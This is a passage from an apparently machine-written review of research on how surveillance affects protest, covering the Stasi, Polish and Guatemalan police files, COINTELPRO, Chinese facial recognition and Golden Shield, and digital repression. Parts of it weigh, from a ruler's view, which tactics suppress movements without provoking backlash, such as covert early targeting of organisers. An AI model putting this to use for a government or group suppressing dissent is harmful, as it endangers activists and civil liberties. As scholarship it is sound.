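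Like an ideological terrorist network, a mass movement is held together by shared values, but it is usually nonviolent and does much of its work in public. Thousands of people may know the demands, the date and the meeting place, and a union or a church already has deputies who can take over. *Explainable multi-agent learning for adaptive terrorist network disruption* cites comparisons in which networks held together by ideology were harder to break up than mafia-type networks, although the mafia-type networks recovered faster.

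Surveillance could make a movement more like the groups Price studied. If organisers expect the police to read everything, they will keep fewer records, trust fewer people and avoid naming deputies. This makes them harder to find but also harder to replace. A new movement may be in this position from the start. A few dozen members planning in private resemble a small armed group or a criminal network much more than they resemble the crowd they hope to bring out.

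The studies of armed groups also track recovery over a longer period than a ruler may need, because some movements have to recover before a deadline. An insurgency that recovers within six months has survived, but a general strike called to stop an unlawful inauguration has failed if its organisers are in jail that week. Replacements who emerge a month later may lead a new movement, but the president will already be in office.

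Arrests may also change how willing everyone else is to take part. Johnston found little sign of backlash after attacks on insurgent leaders, but the supporters of an armed group may already expect such attacks. People who see the police arrest a nurse or a teacher for planning a peaceful strike could react differently. Records of political imprisonment in East Germany are closer evidence, since most of the people the secret police watched there were unarmed.

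## What secret police archives show about preventing protest

East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, kept records of the people it watched, imprisoned and secretly harassed. Outsiders saw little of this at the time, which is also why datasets built from news reports miss most preventive repression. Police files can fill part of the gap because they show how many officers worked in a town, which meetings the police broke up and who went to prison.

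The files are biased in two ways. Researchers can usually read them only after a regime has fallen or somebody has leaked them, so we know more about secret police who eventually failed than about those still in power. The files also cover only the opponents the police noticed, so researchers can't use them to work out what share of organisers the police found.

These police relied on human informants rather than AI. In the 1980s the Stasi had one informant for every 89 citizens (Steinert 2022, *The Impact of Domestic Surveillance on Political Imprisonment*). Some of the effects described below may not carry over to surveillance by software, because they arose from people's suspicion of their colleagues and neighbours.

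### Countries with and without secret police

The broadest evidence comes from *Preventing Dissent* (Choulis, Escribà-Folch and Mehrl, 2024), which compares 111 non-democracies between 1962 and 2010. The paper defines secret police as agencies that targeted political opponents, answered directly to the ruler, kept their members and operations secret, specialised in political intelligence, and used violent methods such as torture or disappearances. The definition excludes anti-terrorism units and military intelligence services.

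Choulis and colleagues measured protest with a score that Chenoweth and other researchers introduced in 2014. It combines eight datasets into a statistical estimate of how much protest a country had in a given year. Choulis and colleagues compared each country's scores in years with and without secret police, adjusting for worldwide changes from year to year and for population, wealth, economic growth and the share of people in politically excluded ethnic groups.

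Having secret police was associated with a score 0.27 lower. The scale has no everyday unit, but this difference is larger than the drop in South Africa after its first multiparty elections in 1994, when the anti-apartheid movement had achieved its main goal. The result hardly changed when Choulis and colleagues also accounted for other factors, such as coup attempts, protests in neighbouring countries and how far the security forces were split into rival agencies.

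The estimate was less certain when the researchers compared only years under the same regime. They suggest that new regimes often abolish the secret police they inherit. If so, much of the main result comes from comparing one regime with its successor, and the two may differ in many other ways that affect protest.

Choulis and colleagues suggest that secret police might reduce protest both by gathering information that lets them arrest activists and break up groups early, and by frightening everyone else with their reputation. The data can't show how much each of these matters. They also can't separate the effects of surveillance from those of violence, because an agency had to practise both to be counted. The study therefore didn't measure the effect of a ruler having surveillance software but no torturers.

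### Surveillance and strikes in Poland

Choulis and colleagues acknowledge that a study of communist Poland found the opposite. Its researchers used formerly classified lists of secret police officers in Upper Silesia, a southern region. Of the region's 297 municipalities, 49 had at least one officer at some point between 1945 and 1989. The researchers compared the number of officers with 276 strikes between 1980 and 1986 by Solidarity, the independent trade union that grew into a mass movement against the government.

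Each additional officer in a municipality was associated with 0.09 standard deviations more protest. The estimate rose to 0.16 when the researchers compared each municipality with itself over time and controlled for events that affected the whole region in a given year. The officers were only part of the surveillance network, but one of their jobs was to recruit informants. Among 23 municipalities with fuller records from 1945 to 1956, those with more officers also had more secret police personnel overall, including informants.

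The researchers also studied a quieter form of resistance. The government made people do unpaid "voluntary" work on Saturdays, and many signed the attendance list and then did nothing. The researchers treated a low value of work per person as a sign of sabotage, and found that each additional officer was associated with 0.07 standard deviations less sabotage.

One objection is that the police would have sent more officers to places where they expected trouble. To address this, the researchers used the secret police's campaign to recruit Catholic priests in the early years of communist rule, which increased surveillance in some towns for reasons unrelated to how discontented people there were.

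The police looked for compromising information about priests, and concentrated on those who drank heavily or had quarrelled with their bishops. Priests who gave in helped recruit others, partly by passing on secrets from confession, which the police used for blackmail. In one area, the network of informants grew from two to 14 within two months in 1952. But the Church opposed the recruitment campaign and decided where priests served, mainly by filling vacancies as older priests retired. Whether a town had a priest who would give in was therefore largely a matter of chance.

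The researchers first used the presence of recruited priests to predict how many officers each municipality had, then tested whether the predicted number was correlated with protest. Because luck in recruiting priests shouldn't depend on local discontent, a correlation would suggest that surveillance caused protest. Municipalities with higher predicted numbers of officers did have more protest and, again, less sabotage.

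This method works only if the recruited priests influenced later protests solely by increasing surveillance. Earlier resistance, the number of officers before 1949 and the town's population in an 1871 census did not predict which towns had recruited priests. But people who discovered that their priest was an informer might have turned against the government for that reason alone. The researchers reply that the priests worked in secret and that about 30 years passed between their recruitment and the strikes. The long gap makes a direct effect less likely, but it also makes it harder to trace how the priests could have influenced the strikes at all.

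To find out why surveillance might lead to protest, the researchers interviewed 20 people and analysed the testimonies of 62 dissidents. Anger was the emotion most closely associated with surveillance in the testimonies. Some people also mentioned fear, and one activist stopped working for the union completely after his first encounters with the secret police.

The other explanation is that people wanted to prove they weren't informers. In 1977 Kazimierz Świtoń joined a Catholic society in Katowice that hosted an opposition group. The members suspected him of working for the police, so they asked him to take part in a public hunger strike, and accepted him once he agreed. At the Katowice steelworks, a new union leader under similar suspicion publicly demanded that the communist managers resign. In Kuran's theory, people hide their opposition because hiding it is safer, but in these cases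 staying quiet had become a risk too.

The finding on sabotage is weaker. The researchers argue that opposition groups, including Solidarity, discouraged sabotage so that the government would have no excuse for violence. But the sabotage figures cover 1975 to 1979, and Solidarity was founded in 1980, so it can't explain them. For the argument to hold, earlier opposition groups would have to have discouraged sabotage too. The figures are also useful only for comparing different municipalities, not for tracking changes within each one.

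### How both findings could be true

A secret police force could reduce protest across a country and still provoke it in the towns it watches most closely. Suppose a country has ten towns with ten protests each. The ruler creates a secret police force, and fear cuts the number to four per town. But in the three towns with the most officers, anger raises it to six.

| | Protests in each of the three closely watched towns | Protests in each of the other seven | Total |
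|---|---|---|---|
| No secret police | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Secret police | 6 | 4 | 46 |

A comparison between countries would show that protest had fallen by more than half, while a comparison between towns within the country would show more protest where there were more officers. The Polish study was designed to remove the effect of anything that affected every town in a given year, which would include fear that had spread across the whole country.

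Poland had secret police throughout the period, so the study can show only the effect of adding officers. The first few officers may make everyone cautious, while later ones may mostly make the surveillance more annoying and easier to notice. Choulis and colleagues, by contrast, recorded only whether a country had secret police, so a small agency counted the same as the Stasi.

Timing may also explain some of the difference. Fear could deter people within days of an arrest, while anger builds up over years. By 1980, people in Upper Silesia had lived with the secret police for more than three decades. But the main Polish comparison used the number of officers in the same year as the strikes, so a slow build-up of anger can't be the whole explanation.

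For nascent movements, the most important limitation is that the research looks at Solidarity strikes. About 26% of Upper Silesians belonged to Solidarity in 1981, and a union of that size could turn anger into a strike very quickly. The researchers think that without Solidarity, anger might have produced only a few spontaneous protests. Their results therefore show how people reacted to surveillance when they had a mass movement to join. Like the data on campaigns since 1900, the strike records leave out any group that the police broke up early.

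The Polish researchers also compared countries, using the US State Department's human rights reports, and found that more surveillance went with more protest both in the early 1980s and in 2019. This is harder to reconcile with Choulis and colleagues' result. However, governments watch people more closely when they are already protesting, and diplomats may then write more about the surveillance. Choulis and colleagues' definition of secret police doesn't depend on how much attention an agency received in a particular year, so their comparison is probably the better guide to how having secret police affects a country.

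The Polish researchers expect digital surveillance to provoke less protest than the kind they studied. In their account, that surveillance led to protest because it was fairly visible, reached into every part of life and never stopped. In 1989, students at a conference noticed an agent secretly taking photographs and escorted him to the door. People are much less likely to notice a search of their phone records. Software also doesn't make people suspect their friends, as informants do, so people have less need to prove their loyalty. The researchers call these ideas speculative. They also suggest that people can escape digital surveillance by staying offline, though this is harder where cameras recognise faces in the street, as in parts of China.

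### Repressing secret meetings and open protests in Guatemala

The evidence closest to early detection comes from Guatemala. According to the National Security Archive (2013), an American research group, the files of Guatemala's National Police run to millions of pages and document surveillance, illegal detention, interrogation and execution. *Political Repression and the Destruction of Dissident Organizations* (2016), by the political scientist Christopher Sullivan, uses the files from 1975 to 1985, during the country's civil war.

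Sullivan compared repression of open challenges to the government with repression of the hidden work of building an organisation, such as holding meetings, training people and raising money. Dissent fell significantly after the police attacked the hidden work, but it increased after they attacked open challenges.

This supports the idea that early repression avoids backlash. It also suggests why studies of repression so often contradict one another, since counting all arrests together would mix two opposite effects.

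In *Undermining Resistance* (2016), Sullivan used the same archive to study how the police chose their targets. The police anticipated challenges by looking for the early activities that new groups depend on, and they directed this kind of repression specifically at groups with radical demands. Police could therefore detect at least some emerging movements without modern software.

The police may have attacked hidden organising in places where dissent was about to fall anyway. To check, Sullivan used reports by human rights organisations. Guatemala's government worried about such reports because they threatened its aid from the United States, and President Carter had cut off military aid over abuses. In municipalities where the organisations had recently exposed a larger share of abuses, the police had a reason to change their behaviour that was not directly connected to dissidents' actions.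 The results agreed with the main findings.

Sullivan is cautious about this test, however. The organisations found it harder to document abuses where repression was worst, so their reports were not independent of earlier repression. The reports also didn't distinguish attacks on secret organising from attacks on open protest, so Sullivan had to use essentially one measure to predict both. The test adds some support, but much less than an experiment would.

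Early repression in Guatemala could include torture and killing. In an interview quoted by Sullivan, a former army officer said the authorities had to handle a squatters' movement in a way that wouldn't "cause waves in the international press". Twelve of the movement's leaders were later abducted, and their tortured bodies were found in a city dump. Terror may have reduced dissent as much as good information did. A government that found the same meetings but only fined the people there might have had much less success.

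Outside attention did not stop the repression in Guatemala but did give the government a reason to hide it, much as in Andirin and colleagues' model.

### Prison and secret harassment in East Germany

Between 1949 and 1989, East Germany imprisoned 200,000 to 250,000 people for political reasons. Steinert and Dworschak (2022), in *Political Imprisonment and Protest Mobilization*, asked whether these imprisonments made people less likely to join the protests that brought down the government in 1989. Almost every county eventually had a large protest, so they measured how long it took each county to have one, counting from the first Monday demonstration in Leipzig on 4 September.

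Counties with more political prisoners between 1985 and 1988 joined the protests sooner. A county with 60 over those four years started protesting about a week earlier than one with nine, and early movers matter most in Granovetter's model.

Counties with more dissidents would probably have had both more prisoners and earlier protests. Steinert and Dworschak tried to account for this using Stasi records of how many suspected dissidents it was watching intensively in each county. They also allowed for population and whether the county was a city. The result held when they replaced the surveillance records with other signs of discontent, such as letters of complaint to the government or protests during the 1953 uprising. Only 69 of the 219 counties had complete records, but using statistical estimates of the missing figures gave similar results.

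The researchers then ran the same test on what the Stasi called decomposition, a programme of secret harassment. Agents spread rumours about dissidents, ruined their careers and sent anonymous love letters to break up their marriages. They also broke into homes and removed objects to make the victims feel they were losing control. Counties where the Stasi did more of this did not protest earlier, and by some estimates protested slightly later. If hidden discontent explained the result for prisons, it should have produced a similar result here, since the Stasi presumably used both methods where it saw the most dissent.

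The difference may be that people knew about the prisons. Steinert and Dworschak interviewed seven former political prisoners, several of whom said their visitors were shocked by how they looked. One had lost 35 kg. Prisoners also formed friendships and taught one another, in cells that held up to 35 people. But many were still in prison in 1989 or had left for West Germany, which bought the freedom of at least 33,000 prisoners. Steinert and Dworschak therefore think the anger of families and colleagues explains more than networks formed in prison do.

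Their study doesn't directly test what happens when police remove organisers. They identified political prisoners by the laws used to convict them, including the law against illegal border crossing, so many of the prisoners had probably wanted to leave the country rather than organise a movement within it. The study also measured when protests started, not how large they became, so it can't show that fewer prisoners would have saved the government.

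Better information could help a ruler avoid this kind of backlash. Steinert's separate study of the Stasi describes the choice of whom to arrest in terms of precision and recall. A regime determined to eliminate all opposition cares most about recall, or catching every dissident, so it imprisons people even when it isn't sure they are dissidents. As it learns more about people, it can leave the harmless ones alone. A regime that mainly wants to save money would favor precision, arresting only people it is sure about, and would make more arrests as its information improved.

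Steinert considers East Germany an example of the first kind, and the records are consistent with that view. In counties with more informants per person, or more informants for each person under investigation, the Stasi imprisoned fewer people the following year. Moving from a low to a high number of informants reduced the expected number of political imprisonments by about five. The Stasi also used more decomposition where there were more informants per person, though this finding did not appear in every version of the analysis.

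The two East German studies suggest that good surveillance can make repression less visible and less likely to provoke people. The link is tentative, because people may have been more careful in counties with many informants, leaving the Stasi fewer people to arrest. Steinert doubts this, since most people didn't know how many informants were around them. If surveillance does make repression less visible, a fall in the number of political prisoners could mean that a government is watching its people more effectively, rather than becoming more tolerant.

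Even this surveillance did not save East Germany's government. Between mid-October and November 1989, the Stasi counted almost 400 demonstrations with more than two million participants. Soviet troops had helped the government put down the last major uprising, in 1953, but Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev had now made clear that they would not intervene again. The country had no other major protest movement in the 36 years between. Surveillance may have helped prevent one, but so may people's knowledge of what had happened in 1953, and it is hard to separate the two effects using the archives.

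### Distrust after the Stasi

Collective action depends on trust, because people planning a strike have to believe that nobody in the room will report them. In *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (2019), Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch studied whether the Stasi's informants did lasting damage to this kind of trust.

Lichter and colleagues compared neighbouring counties on opposite sides of district borders. East Germany's central government made nearly all political decisions, but each Stasi district office chose its own surveillance strategy. Two such counties could therefore have similar economies and histories but very different numbers of informants. The researchers used only the part of the difference in informant numbers that came from district-wide strategy, which reduced the risk that they were just measuring how rebellious a particular county was.

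After Germany reunified in 1990, people in counties that had been more heavily watched trusted strangers less. A one-standard-deviation increase in informant density, equal to more than a third of the average, lowered trust by 0.1 standard deviations. People in these counties were also less interested in politics and less likely to intend to vote. They earned 84 euros less a month and spent more time unemployed.

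An effect of 0.1 standard deviations is small for any one person, but it lasted for years after the Stasi was gone. The lower interest in politics also suggests that surveillance can weaken the habits future movements rely on, even if the police arrest no one.

It is less clear whether people distrusted each other this much while the Stasi was still watching them. Lichter and colleagues measured trust after reunification, and Steinert notes that many East Germans discovered who had spied on them only when the archives opened. Some of the distrust may therefore have come from that discovery, and distrust that arose after 1990 could not have helped the government prevent protest in the 1980s.

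Distrust doesn't always keep people from organising, either. In Poland it led some activists to take greater public risks to show which side they were on. It also isolated people. The novelist Stanisław Lem lost his mentor, who wrongly suspected him of working for the secret police. Lem later began to defy the government openly. Suspicion may do more harm to a small group whose members can't safely test one another than to a movement that can ask newcomers to prove themselves in public.

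### COINTELPRO

Democracies have also run secret programmes against protest movements. The best documented is COINTELPRO, which the FBI started in 1956 to undermine the American Communist Party and later extended to civil rights groups, the anti-war movement and the Ku Klux Klan. Agents spread false information, turned members against one another and infiltrated groups with informants.

*Patterning of Repression* (Cunningham, 2003) analysed 2,487 FBI memos about the New Left, the student and anti-war movements of the 1960s. It found that FBI headquarters singled out organisations that were visible nationally and expected its local offices to act against every chapter, including those the offices had reported as inactive. Whether a group was large, active or violent did not directly determine how the FBI acted, even though it should have if the FBI was concentrating on the most serious threats.

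Better information would not have corrected this mistake, because the local agents already had it and their superiors overruled them. The FBI's focus on famous organisations also made it easier for lesser-known groups to escape notice. A controller using AI could make the same mistake if officials chose the targets for bureaucratic reasons and used the software to find more of them.

In a later book reviewed by INDY Week, Cunningham concludes that the FBI tried to control the Klan's violence but to eliminate the New Left. In North Carolina, where the FBI's Charlotte office counted 124 chapters of the United Klans of America in the early 1960s, agents secretly encouraged members to join a rival Klan group that informants controlled. Infiltration therefore let the FBI redirect members of a movement without arresting them.

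It is uncertain how much COINTELPRO weakened these movements. The United Klans collapsed within a few years, and the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee, a leading civil rights organisation, had collapsed by 1970, according to New Politics' *New Light on the KKK*. But movements also collapse because of internal disputes, exhaustion or changes in the law, and there was no comparable set of American movements that the FBI left alone. The memos are better evidence of whom the FBI targeted than of what would have happened without COINTELPRO.

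In *What if she's from the FBI?* (2008), Cunningham and Noakes describe how surveillance harms both organisations and individual activists, directly and indirectly, and argue that researchers had given too little attention to how activists experienced it. The question in the title illustrates one of these harms, because a group that has to ask it about every new member will find it harder to grow.

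The Church Committee, a Senate inquiry, later examined the programme. Its staff report, *COINTELPRO* (1976), says that "counterintelligence" was the wrong name for what was covert action within the United States. It lists the programme's purposes as protecting national security, preventing violence, and maintaining the existing social and political order. The table of contents in AARC's online copy, *Book III*, shows that the report also covers the FBI's disregard for legal restrictions and its efforts to stop people from speaking.

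Activists, not the courts or Congress, uncovered COINTELPRO. In March 1971, they broke into an FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, stole files and sent them to news organisations. The FBI ended the programme that year, 15 years after it began. The exposure worked because newspapers were free to publish the files and Congress was free to investigate. A captured government that also controlled the press and the legislature could have arrested the burglars and continued the programme.

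## Statistical studies and experiments on digital surveillance

In Poland, human informants seem to have provoked some of the people they watched. Cameras and databases attract less attention, so they might reduce protest without causing as much anger. Researchers have looked for these effects in police purchases, local budgets, records of killings and surveys. Much of the evidence comes from China, whose Ministry of Finance keeps a database of what local police forces buy.

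### Facial recognition and unrest in China

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied whether facial recognition reduces unrest. They searched almost three million Chinese government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for purchases from firms that make the technology. In one contract, a city police department in Heilongjiang Province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people. They took their data on unrest, 9,267 events between 2014 and 2020, from a database that software compiles from news reports.

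When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, its police bought about 0.2 standard deviations more facial recognition technology in the next quarter. If the technology works, it then reduces unrest, which affects what the police buy later. A simple comparison could therefore show more unrest in places with more facial recognition even if the technology was reducing unrest.

The researchers used the weather to avoid part of this problem, since some weather makes protests more likely and the police can't control it. Suppose two cities have the same protest-friendly weather during a period of unrest across China, but only one city's police have already bought a lot of facial recognition. If unrest rises less in that city, the technology may be the reason.

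To define protest-friendly weather, Beraja and colleagues had a program search combinations of 18 measurements, such as rain, thunder and visibility, for those that best predicted unrest. The program also took into account whether there was unrest elsewhere in China on the same day, because the weather makes little difference when nobody is planning to protest. In simplified form, they then estimated

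*unrest = a × weather + b × AI + c × (weather × AI)*,

where *AI* is the amount the police had bought by the previous quarter. All the quantities are in standard deviations from their averages. The important number is *c*, which shows how the effect of the weather changes as the police acquire more AI.

In the main estimate, *a* was 0.918 and *c* was −0.227. With an average amount of police AI, one standard deviation more protest-friendly weather was therefore associated with 0.918 standard deviations more unrest. With police AI one standard deviation above average, the figure was 0.918 − 0.227 = 0.691, about a quarter lower. The researchers repeated the calculation with other variables in place of police AI.

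| What the prefecture had more of | Effect of the weather (*a*) | Change in that effect (*c*) | Standard error of *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police facial recognition | 0.918 | −0.227 | 0.115 |
| Police facial recognition and cameras together | 0.911 | −0.569 | 0.228 |
| Facial recognition bought by other public bodies | 0.938 | −0.044 | 0.030 |
| Unrest in the previous quarter | 0.977 | −0.011 | 0.019 |

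Beraja and colleagues put the reduction from AI and cameras together at half, but the figures in the table imply about 62%. Cameras alone did not effectively suppress unrest.

The standard errors are large, so for police AI alone, the data are consistent with anything from almost no reduction to a reduction of about half. The estimate was slightly larger and more precise, at −0.266 with a standard error of 0.125, when the researchers controlled for the local economy, population and government revenue together.

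The comparison with other public bodies, such as schools and hospitals, tests whether well-run or technologically advanced cities have less unrest anyway. If they do, AI bought by a hospital should be associated with the same reduction in unrest as AI bought by the police. The estimate for the other bodies was much smaller and could easily be due to chance. However, the difference between the two estimates is only about one and a half times its standard error, if the errors are independent, so the test doesn't completely rule out that explanation.

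The study's evidence that AI limits surges of unrest is stronger than its evidence that AI lowers the usual level. In average weather, one standard deviation more police AI was associated with only 0.008 standard deviations less unrest, and prefectures with more AI and cameras together had more unrest. Since police buy this equipment where they expect trouble, these comparisons may hide a real reduction. The weather method avoids some of this bias, but officials still chose how much AI each prefecture had, rather than assigning it at random.

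A year after buying AI, police departments were also hiring significantly fewer people, and a larger share of the new staff worked at desks rather than on patrol. A ruler who needs fewer officers on the street faces fewer people who might refuse an order, though he still depends on the staff who run the system.

Beraja and colleagues conclude that AI contributes part of the Chinese state's power to coerce, but they caution that they do not see it as the main reason for the country's political stability. They also found that police purchases helped the technology advance. Two years after winning their first police contract in a prefecture with recent unrest, firms had produced about 49% more software, including products for commercial customers. This finding suggests that repression helps fund better surveillance technology, whereas Dragu and Lupu's model takes improvements in technology as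 given.

### What the Chinese data leave out

Only about a quarter of the events that Beraja and colleagues counted were protests. The others were public demands, such as for a change of policy, and threats, such as to boycott. The effects were similar for all three, which makes it less likely that censorship of the most sensitive events explains the result. The counts were also close to those from Radio Free Asia, an American-funded broadcaster. But no news source would report a new movement that the police had broken up in private.

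The unrest data end in 2020, before police could use today's language models to search messages or combine records. Facial recognition also differs from network analysis because it can identify people in a crowd but can't show who recruited them or who chose the date of a protest. The study therefore can't show whether police can find organisers by mapping contacts.

It is also unclear how the technology reduced unrest. Police might have recognised people at one protest and detained them before the next, or people might have stayed at home because they expected to be recognised. Detention requires accurate software and officers who act on its results, while deterrence depends more on what people believe the software can do.

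*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a paper for an August 2026 conference, uses software to find cameras in 8.2 million street-view images of China and compares their locations with those of 136,330 protests. Cities with more facial recognition had fewer protests, especially where there were many cameras. The number of cameras alone had no reliable effect on the total number of protests in a city.

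Cameras affected where people protested. There were fewer protests near the most heavily watched places, but only within 200 metres, and some protests appear to have moved to between 200 and 400 metres away. The study concludes that cameras mostly make protesters move, while facial recognition lets the authorities target organisers before a movement grows.

The evidence for moving is more direct than the evidence for targeting. The abstract describes data on protests, cameras and purchases but not arrests, so it can't show that the police reached organisers first. People may have been more afraid of a system that could identify them than of an ordinary camera. As in the earlier study, police may also have bought facial recognition in response to unrest, and the abstract doesn't explain how the study accounted for this.

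*Seeing Protest Before It Happens* (2026), a conference abstract from May, covers predictive surveillance in China, Nigeria and the United States. Its author expects such systems to reduce protest in democracies as well as dictatorships, and to push the remaining movements towards more formal organisation and less public activity. The preliminary analysis found that predictive monitoring was associated with less mobilisation and with changes in tactics. But the abstract gives no figures and does not explain how the analysis separates the effect of surveillance from the reasons governments adopt it.

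The author also expects the largest reductions in spontaneous protests that pose little threat. That would be surprising if the systems worked mainly by forecasting, because EMBERS and similar systems were worst at forecasting spontaneous protests. It would make more sense if people with mild grievances were the easiest to frighten.

### More arrests, less spending on welfare

A ruler can also prevent protest by keeping people reasonably content. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu 2020) argues that digital surveillance gives rulers less reason to do so. In Xu's theory, a successful protest needs both radicals, who are likely to organise it, and moderates, who supply the numbers. A ruler who can't tell them apart may spend money on welfare and public services so that the moderates stay at home. Once surveillance identifies the radicals, the ruler can arrest them instead, which is cheaper.

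Xu tested this in about 3,000 Chinese counties and urban districts, using the staged introduction of the Golden Shield Project, a national police surveillance system. Its first phase linked population databases to identity checks in hotels, internet cafés and transport ticket offices. If someone on a local blacklist booked a ticket to Beijing to petition the government, the system alerted the local police, who could send officers to stop the journey. The police already had the person's name, so they did not have to predict a protest or map anyone's contacts.

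About 40 prefectures had completed the first phase by 2005, ahead of about 280 others. Xu found that public security spending in counties in the early prefectures rose by 11.6% relative to the others by one method, and by 3.6% by another that accounted for each county's spending the year before. Xu treats these estimates as upper and lower limits.

Welfare spending grew more slowly in the early counties. Relative to the others, they spent about 29 million yuan more on public security and 31 million less on welfare, though the welfare estimate is uncertain (standard error about 12 million). Spending on agriculture also grew more slowly, while education spending showed no clear difference. The combined shortfall was larger than the rise in security spending, so Xu argues that counties were not simply moving money from welfare to the police.

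The second phase added networks of street cameras. Xu measured repression by counting political prisoners in a database maintained for a US congressional commission. Counties that received the cameras early had about 0.1 more new political prisoners a year than other counties, a large difference given that the average was 0.13. The difference remained when Xu left out Tibet, Xinjiang and Beijing, where repression was heaviest.

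In East Germany, by contrast, having more informants was associated with fewer political prisoners. Steinert distinguishes regimes that want to save money, which make more arrests as their information improves, from regimes determined to eliminate all opposition. Xu's results fit the first type.

By 2017, the two groups of counties no longer differed in new political prisoners. Xu suggests that the police may already have arrested most dissidents, or that people may have learned to hide. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, which have opposite implications for a ruler.

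Xu's study also shows what governments did with surveillance but does not measure whether protests became rarer. Some of its evidence on public services is indirect. Counties with the new cameras produced less grain, cotton and oil crops, which Xu uses as a sign of weaker government support for agriculture. Harvests may have fallen for other reasons, such as construction on farmland.

### Internet access and killings in Syria

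Rulers who block the internet to disrupt organisers may also lose information about them. Gohdes (2020), in *Repression Technology*, studied this trade-off in the Syrian civil war, using data that distinguish the government's targeted killings from its untargeted ones. Gohdes argues that leaving the internet on let the government watch what people said and use more targeted violence, particularly in areas it did not fully control, while restricting access made its violence less selective.

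In an earlier presentation, Gohdes (2014) reported that about one in four killings were targeted where the internet was fully accessible, compared with fewer than one in ten where there was no access.

These shares don't prove that surveillance caused more targeted killings. Suppose government forces kill 100 people in an area, 25 of them individually targeted. If they then cut the internet and kill another 200 people by shelling, the targeted share falls from 25% to about 8%, although the number of targeted killings hasn't changed. The government may also have cut access where it was planning to attack, in which case the attack, rather than the lack of information, would explain the untargeted deaths.

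The Syrian government could both watch the network and shut it down. Hertie School's *The connection between internet accessibility and state violence* quotes Gohdes as saying that the government had a history of using telecommunications to spy on its population and had expanded this to social media. A working connection can therefore be dangerous for organisers. A shutdown makes it harder for them to coordinate, but it may also make it harder for the government to find them.

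Syria was at war and its government was killing people on a huge scale, so the evidence is more relevant to a ruler already willing to use extreme violence than to one who hopes to stop a strike with a few dozen arrests.

### Comparing dictatorships

*Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020) reports that protest has become a more common way for dictatorships to fall. From 1946 to 2000, coups removed about a third of the regimes that fell and protests removed 16%. From 2001 to 2017, coups removed about 9% and protests removed 23%.

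Frantz and colleagues tested whether digital repression reduces this threat. They combined experts' ratings of six practices into one score. The practices were monitoring social media, censoring it, shutting it down, shutting down the internet, filtering it, and replacing popular platforms with ones the government controls. They then looked at how protest changed as each regime's score rose or fell, allowing for its technical capacity, population and other factors.

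On average, 58% of dictatorships had at least one anti-government protest in a given year. A one-unit rise in the score, slightly more than a standard deviation, lowered the chance of a protest the following year by 4 to 6 percentage points. In a second test, the number of protests fell by roughly 6% to 10%. The first effect weakened over the period and the second strengthened, so the results don't show a simple trend towards more effective repression.

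The researchers used the previous year's score so that protests could not affect the score used to explain them. This helps establish the order of events, but a government might step up digital repression at the same time as it jails opposition leaders or bans meetings, and those measures could cause some of the fall in protest.

Digital repression was also associated with more torture and political killing. Frantz and colleagues think this is because digital repression helps governments choose their victims. Their example is Egypt, where the government used software on dissidents' phones to read their files and email, follow their movements and see whom they contacted. By 2019, at least 33 opposition figures had reportedly been arrested as a result. This kind of surveillance is closer to network analysis than facial recognition is, although the government could also read what people had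 written.

There was much less evidence that digital repression kept dictators in power. Regimes with higher scores were about 1.3 percentage points less likely to fall each year, compared with an average annual risk of 3.7%. But this result was not statistically significant under other standard methods, and the effect was close to zero when each regime was compared with itself over time. Only 41 regimes in the sample fell, so even a useful amount of protection would be hard to detect.

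The score combines surveillance with censorship and shutdowns, though these can work against each other. In Syria, for example, a shutdown may have deprived the government of information. The study is therefore evidence that digital repression as a whole reduces protest somewhat, but it can't show how much of the reduction comes from surveillance.

### An experiment with Chinese students

Experiments can isolate the effect of surveillance more cleanly because the researcher randomly chooses who is told about it. In *The Unintrusive Nature of Digital Surveillance and Its Social Consequences*, Xu surveyed 539 students at two Chinese universities in March 2019. Xu used paper questionnaires because students might have censored their answers online if they thought the government could see them.

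The students read about an imaginary dispute in which their university had moved them from a new dormitory to an old one in bad condition and refused to refund the price difference. Students were discussing whether to complain online to the Ministry of Education. The students also read that a complaint was more likely to succeed if more people joined, and that participants could face interrogation and a mark on their record.

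Xu then randomly assigned the students to three groups. One read that the university used student informants, who reported on others for personal gain. Another read that it used digital surveillance without informants. The control group read that the university did not know who was taking part. The main results come from 353 students who answered the same questions before and after reading.

| Outcome | Average answer | Effect of informants | Effect of digital surveillance |
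|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to join the complaint (1 to 4) | 2.3 | No clear effect | −0.28 |
| Share of other students expected to join | 43.7% | −17.9 percentage points | −15.8 percentage points |
| Trust in other students (0 to 10) | 6.1 | −1.4 | −0.6 |
| Approval of the university (0 to 10) | 5.2 | −1.4 | No clear effect |

Digital surveillance made students less willing to join, but it damaged trust and the university's standing less than informants did. This supports the Polish researchers' suggestion that digital surveillance provokes less anger. Informants also seemed to make students less willing to join, but the effect was statistically significant only in an alternative analysis.

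Surveillance had its largest effect on what students expected others to do. In a threshold model, lowering these expectations could stop a protest even if no one's own threshold changed. A student who would join if 40% of the others did might sign up when expecting 44% to join, but not when expecting 28%. Xu's analysis suggests that surveillance deterred students mainly by changing these expectations rather than by reducing trust. This is less certain, because Xu randomized the surveillance but not the expectations.

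Digital surveillance made students less willing to complain online, but barely affected their willingness to complain in front of other students. Some organising might therefore move to face-to-face conversations, where informants would be more useful than software to a ruler.

### From answers to behaviour

Students in Xu's experiment answered a questionnaire and did not have to decide whether to join a real protest. They could claim to be brave without taking a risk, or answer cautiously because the questionnaire had just mentioned punishment. In a real dispute, friends might persuade someone to join, or a parent might persuade them not to. The experiment is therefore better evidence that surveillance changes what people expect than that it would change turnout by a particular amount.

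The experiment also compared surveillance with none, which differs from the choice a real government faces. Students in the control group read that the university did not know who was taking part. Chinese students already live with a great deal of surveillance, and adding more might have a smaller effect than the experiment found.

Xu argues that because students are especially likely to protest, surveillance should deter other people even more, and that it should deter people more from a dangerous political protest than from a housing complaint. Neither conclusion necessarily follows. People willing to risk prison for a cause may be harder to frighten than people annoyed about a dormitory, and a few of them can start a movement.

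Xu checked the results outside a university by using a national survey that was already under way in August 2015, when explosions at the port of Tianjin killed 173 people. Censorship on Weibo rose about tenfold afterwards. Internet users interviewed just after the explosions were less likely than those interviewed just before to think that the law protected their right to criticise the government, and more likely to expect officials to obstruct petitions. Trust in other people did not clearly differ between the two groups.

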